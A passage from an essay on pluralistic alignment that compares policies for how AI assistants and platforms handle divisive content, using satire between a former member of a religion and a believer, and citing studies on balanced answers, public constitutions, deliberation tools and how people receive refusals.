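If she only asks what the dispute is about, the assistant describes the range of views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to include every reasonable view, meaning every view that has some evidence behind it or that a large share of people hold. Both forms rest on viewpoint neutrality and on Mill's belief that people should hear opposing opinions at their most persuasive.

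People on both sides seem to like such answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Five models answered normally. GPT-5.4 also argued each side's case and wrote a balanced answer with one short paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

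| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's normal answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT's balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Stray and colleagues define the neutral answer in two steps. They discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. From the rest, they pick the answer that the two sides rate most equally. Grok's normal answer shows why they need both steps. It pleased the two sides almost equally, but both liked the balanced answer more. The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60 percent of issues, and each side rated it only 0.06 lower than an answer that favored that side.

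This policy did much worse on a few subjects. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' by 14 percent on moving police funds to social services, because some people objected to hearing from the other side at all. "There are not two sides of this coin," one participant wrote about school vouchers. The participant was making the main objection to the policy, that a bad argument looks more respectable beside a good one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, although they say models are poor at this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers should check that people really hold or defend the views a model lists.

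Presenting only two sides can also leave out other views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models represented their views on 60 questions. They grouped participants by how they voted on each other's statements, and counted a view as covered if the people who held it rated an answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. They found six views on gun control, so an answer covering only two would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if about two-thirds of people held one of those two. The models, which are now old, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. An assistant that gave one paragraph to each changing-room post would leave out people who want individual cubicles for everyone.

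A balanced answer doesn't help the former member, who asked for satire. Under a policy of helping both sides, the system would write her a one-sided piece and do the same for the believer. But it would also write the accounts joke for a man who wants believers to lose their jobs. The policy therefore needs a limit, which a developer could base on who the target is or on what the text says about people.

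### Protecting the more vulnerable group

The reason to set the limit by target is equal security, and here that means cutting the accounts joke. But the policy becomes hard to apply when the believer asks for satire of his own. Former members of a small religion are probably fewer than its followers, and some have lost their families. An assistant might then refuse both sides, protecting believers from the former member's jokes and her from theirs. In the changing-room dispute, the ranking of the two groups would determine which post survived.

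A more careful version gives the vulnerable group extra weight without giving it a veto. The averages from Stray and colleagues show how that would work, although their groups are political sides and neither is necessarily vulnerable. Suppose a developer gives the liberal side a share *w* of the total weight:

weighted approval = *w* × (liberal side) + (1 − *w*) × (conservative side)

With equal weights, the balanced answer scores 0.685 and GPT's normal answer 0.66. Liberals like the normal answer slightly better, but it scores higher overall only when *w*, the weight on liberals, exceeds about 73 percent. So if some answer is acceptable to both groups, giving one group moderately more weight doesn't change which answer wins, and the developer can avoid the argument about who is more vulnerable. Ranking the groups matters when no such answer exists. The accounts joke doesn't seem to be such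 a case, because replacing it with a joke about the creation story would probably satisfy most people on both sides.

This policy makes more sense for a platform than for an assistant. Hostile posts reach their targets and accumulate, whereas an assistant's draft may never leave the conversation. A platform can also see some of the evidence the policy requires, such as whether abuse is driving members of one group away.

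### Criticizing ideas but not persons

A developer who looks at the text doesn't need a ranking. Under the rule that Meta and OpenAI already apply in some form, the former member could attack anything her old religion teaches but could not call its followers unfit for work. The believer could have a satire of former members' arguments, or of how often they bring up the religion, but not one saying that their families are right to disown them. The principle is that people, unlike doctrines, have interests and standing to lose.

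Both changing-room posts stay up, since each argues for a rule and neither insults anyone. But critics have their best case here, because each side may hear contempt in the other's definition of a woman. If such definitions counted as contempt, the platform would have to remove both posts or decide the dispute.

The best reply is to look at what the writer does with the definition. "Changing rooms should admit people by sex" proposes a rule for everybody that people can argue against. Putting the same belief in a caption under a child's photograph taunts her. This test won't settle every case, and members of the Oversight Board disagreed about similar captions. But the test lets both sides state their views on the policy, which removing both posts would not.

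Defenders of equal security object that a rule worded the same for everyone protects people unequally when some have more to lose. They are right, but contempt for a secure majority seldom has much value either, so a rule that forbids contempt for everyone gives up little to protect those who need it.

### Letting the user or operator choose

Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable if it can faithfully reflect a perspective that someone picks for it. A former member could set her assistant to be irreverent, a believer could set his to be devout, and the maker of a prayer app could turn satire off. The policy rests on autonomy, since adults can decide for themselves what to read and write.

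Many people would choose to hear from their own side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot; 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2 percent of conservatives the right-leaning one. Models may also favor a user's side without any setting that tells them to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. But in the study by Stray and colleagues, a balanced answer reduced each side's approval so little that many people might be content with a balanced default.

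The more serious objection is that the satire is about believers, who have no control over the former member's settings. A defender can reply that they have no control over what she writes herself either. This is a fair answer for satire of doctrine but a weak one for the accounts joke, which could lead to somebody losing their job. So even a steerable model needs fixed limits, set by somebody other than the user.

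Letting readers choose what they see works better for them. If each of the two users could mute posts about changing rooms, neither would have to see the other's, and both posts could stay up. Muting doesn't help a user who fears that other people will read the post and act on it, but that fear is about what the rule for changing rooms should be, which the platform can't settle.

When the operator chooses, users may not know whose values they are getting. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one field, models reached similarly accurate answers even though their decision processes differed greatly in how closely they followed an organization's policy, so checking only the answers could miss the difference. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's known leanings and where they come from. A prayer app could use its label to tell users that it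 doesn't write religious satire.

### Leaving the rule to a public process

An AI system could follow the public by giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. Sorensen and colleagues call such a model distributionally pluralistic. This approach is useful for simulating a survey but bad for making decisions. If 60 percent of the public would write the satire, the model would write it for about 60 percent of the people who asked, and the former member might get it on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Models also imitate the public poorly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that their answers differed from real survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points.

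The alternative is to ask real people for the rule. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help draft a constitution for a model in 2023. Participants submitted statements about how AI should behave and voted on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on the result. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was just as helpful. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that it tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to discuss them. Reframing would do little to satisfy the former member. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, as they do when opposing groups both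 claim harm.

OpenAI tried something similar in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of requests, and GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by how well they followed the company's Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. They agreed least near the limits of acceptable speech, on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI kept the final decision and adopted only some of the changes the results suggested.

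In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants wrote to describe what they wanted from an answer. Many contradict each other. When an invented manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, one criterion called for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone that didn't scold him. The researchers also made a shorter list with up to four compatible criteria per request, which they acknowledge often reflects the group's dominant views.

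The main objection to using a public constitution is that it may overlook small groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process behind the constitution as a kind of majority rule. If one person in a thousand belongs to a small religion, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one believer and quite possibly no former members. The public could then approve a rule about believers and former members without hearing from either group.

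Deliberation may help. In the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground, each member of a small group first writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticize that statement, and the system revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 5,734 people in which participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at just over 56 percent, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

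The design avoids one problem with adding up distress. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that compares how strongly people feel gives them a reason to exaggerate, whereas a ranking records only their order of preference. The machine at first gave minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and more than that after the round of criticism. A small group could therefore have some influence, but only if its members took part.

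Opposing groups may also agree only on something vague. Both sides might endorse "everyone should be safe in a changing room", but a moderator couldn't use that to decide on either post. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* attributes to Volpe the philosophical objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A panel that must choose between definite rules, and can publish a dissent, would be more useful here than one looking for a statement everybody likes.

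Few people have time for panels, so *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. Most of the 746 participants would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred an agent to a single AI that heard their views and decided alone. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. A group that learned this could gain an advantage, as it could by filing more reports.

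One side will probably lose under any method. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) tested ways to make losing easier to accept. Participants who saw a visualization reported more respect for people who supported proposals they themselves opposed, while an interview made no clear difference. The rule may also not last, because public opinion can shift. Several teams funded by OpenAI found that opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*.

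Still, someone has to choose among these policies. Unlike the others, a public process gives a former member who dislikes the rule less reason to resent it if people like her helped write it.

### Why a platform and an assistant may need different policies

An assistant's draft is first read only by the person who asked for it, while a post on a platform reaches people who didn't ask to see it. A platform therefore has more reason to worry about the people a post targets and to let readers filter what they see. The platform can also leave a post up without recommending it.

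But the same rule can restrict a speaker more on a platform. An assistant can leave out one joke, while a moderator usually can't edit a post, so removing one contemptuous line means removing the whole post. This is another reason for platforms to require clearer evidence of contempt than assistants do.

A platform could narrow the difference by intervening before anyone posts. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI tool that suggested messages. She could accept, change or ignore them. Both people became more willing to let their opponents express their views, and neither changed position on the policy. A user about to post a sneer could get a similar suggestion and keep her argument.

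### What to say when declining or adding context

How a model declines a request matters a great deal to the person who asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States judged answers to ambiguous requests, some of which could lead to offensive language. In one, the user wanted classic jokes, either for a lighthearted book or to reuse in a way that might offend particular groups.

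People reacted worse to every kind of refusal than to full help, and worst to a flat "I can't answer that." Partial help, which stayed general without saying that anything was missing, worsened reactions less than half as much. Refusals that gave a reason fell in between, slightly ahead of offers of a safer topic, and scored particularly well on transparency. The user's motive made little difference to these reactions. The study covered only assistants and didn't compare people by politics or religion.

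Partial help of that kind is flawed because it works partly by hiding the refusal. A deliberately weak satire would also fail the former member, who might never learn that a rule was the reason. The assistant could instead give her nearly everything and say what it left out: "I left out the joke about accounts because it treats believers as unfit for a job. Here's one about the flood instead." This explains the omission by pointing to the text, without guessing at her motives.

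There is better evidence on how each side receives added context. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people rated 4 percent of balanced answers very low, compared with 14 percent of one-sided ones. But they noticed when a model took sides in passing. One person complained that Claude had called a view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Such remarks matter even if the model is right, because a chatbot that seems politically biased is less persuasive, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

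Adding a caveat about prejudice to the former member's satire would therefore probably annoy her without persuading her. If the assistant adds one anyway, it should add a comparable caveat to the believer's satire of people who leave. In many cases it could leave out both, since people who ask for satire know that it is unfair.

A platform that keeps both changing-room posts will disappoint two users. It should send them exactly the same message, which could be: "We kept this post because it argues for a rule and doesn't attack anyone. You can mute this subject and report any reply that insults you."
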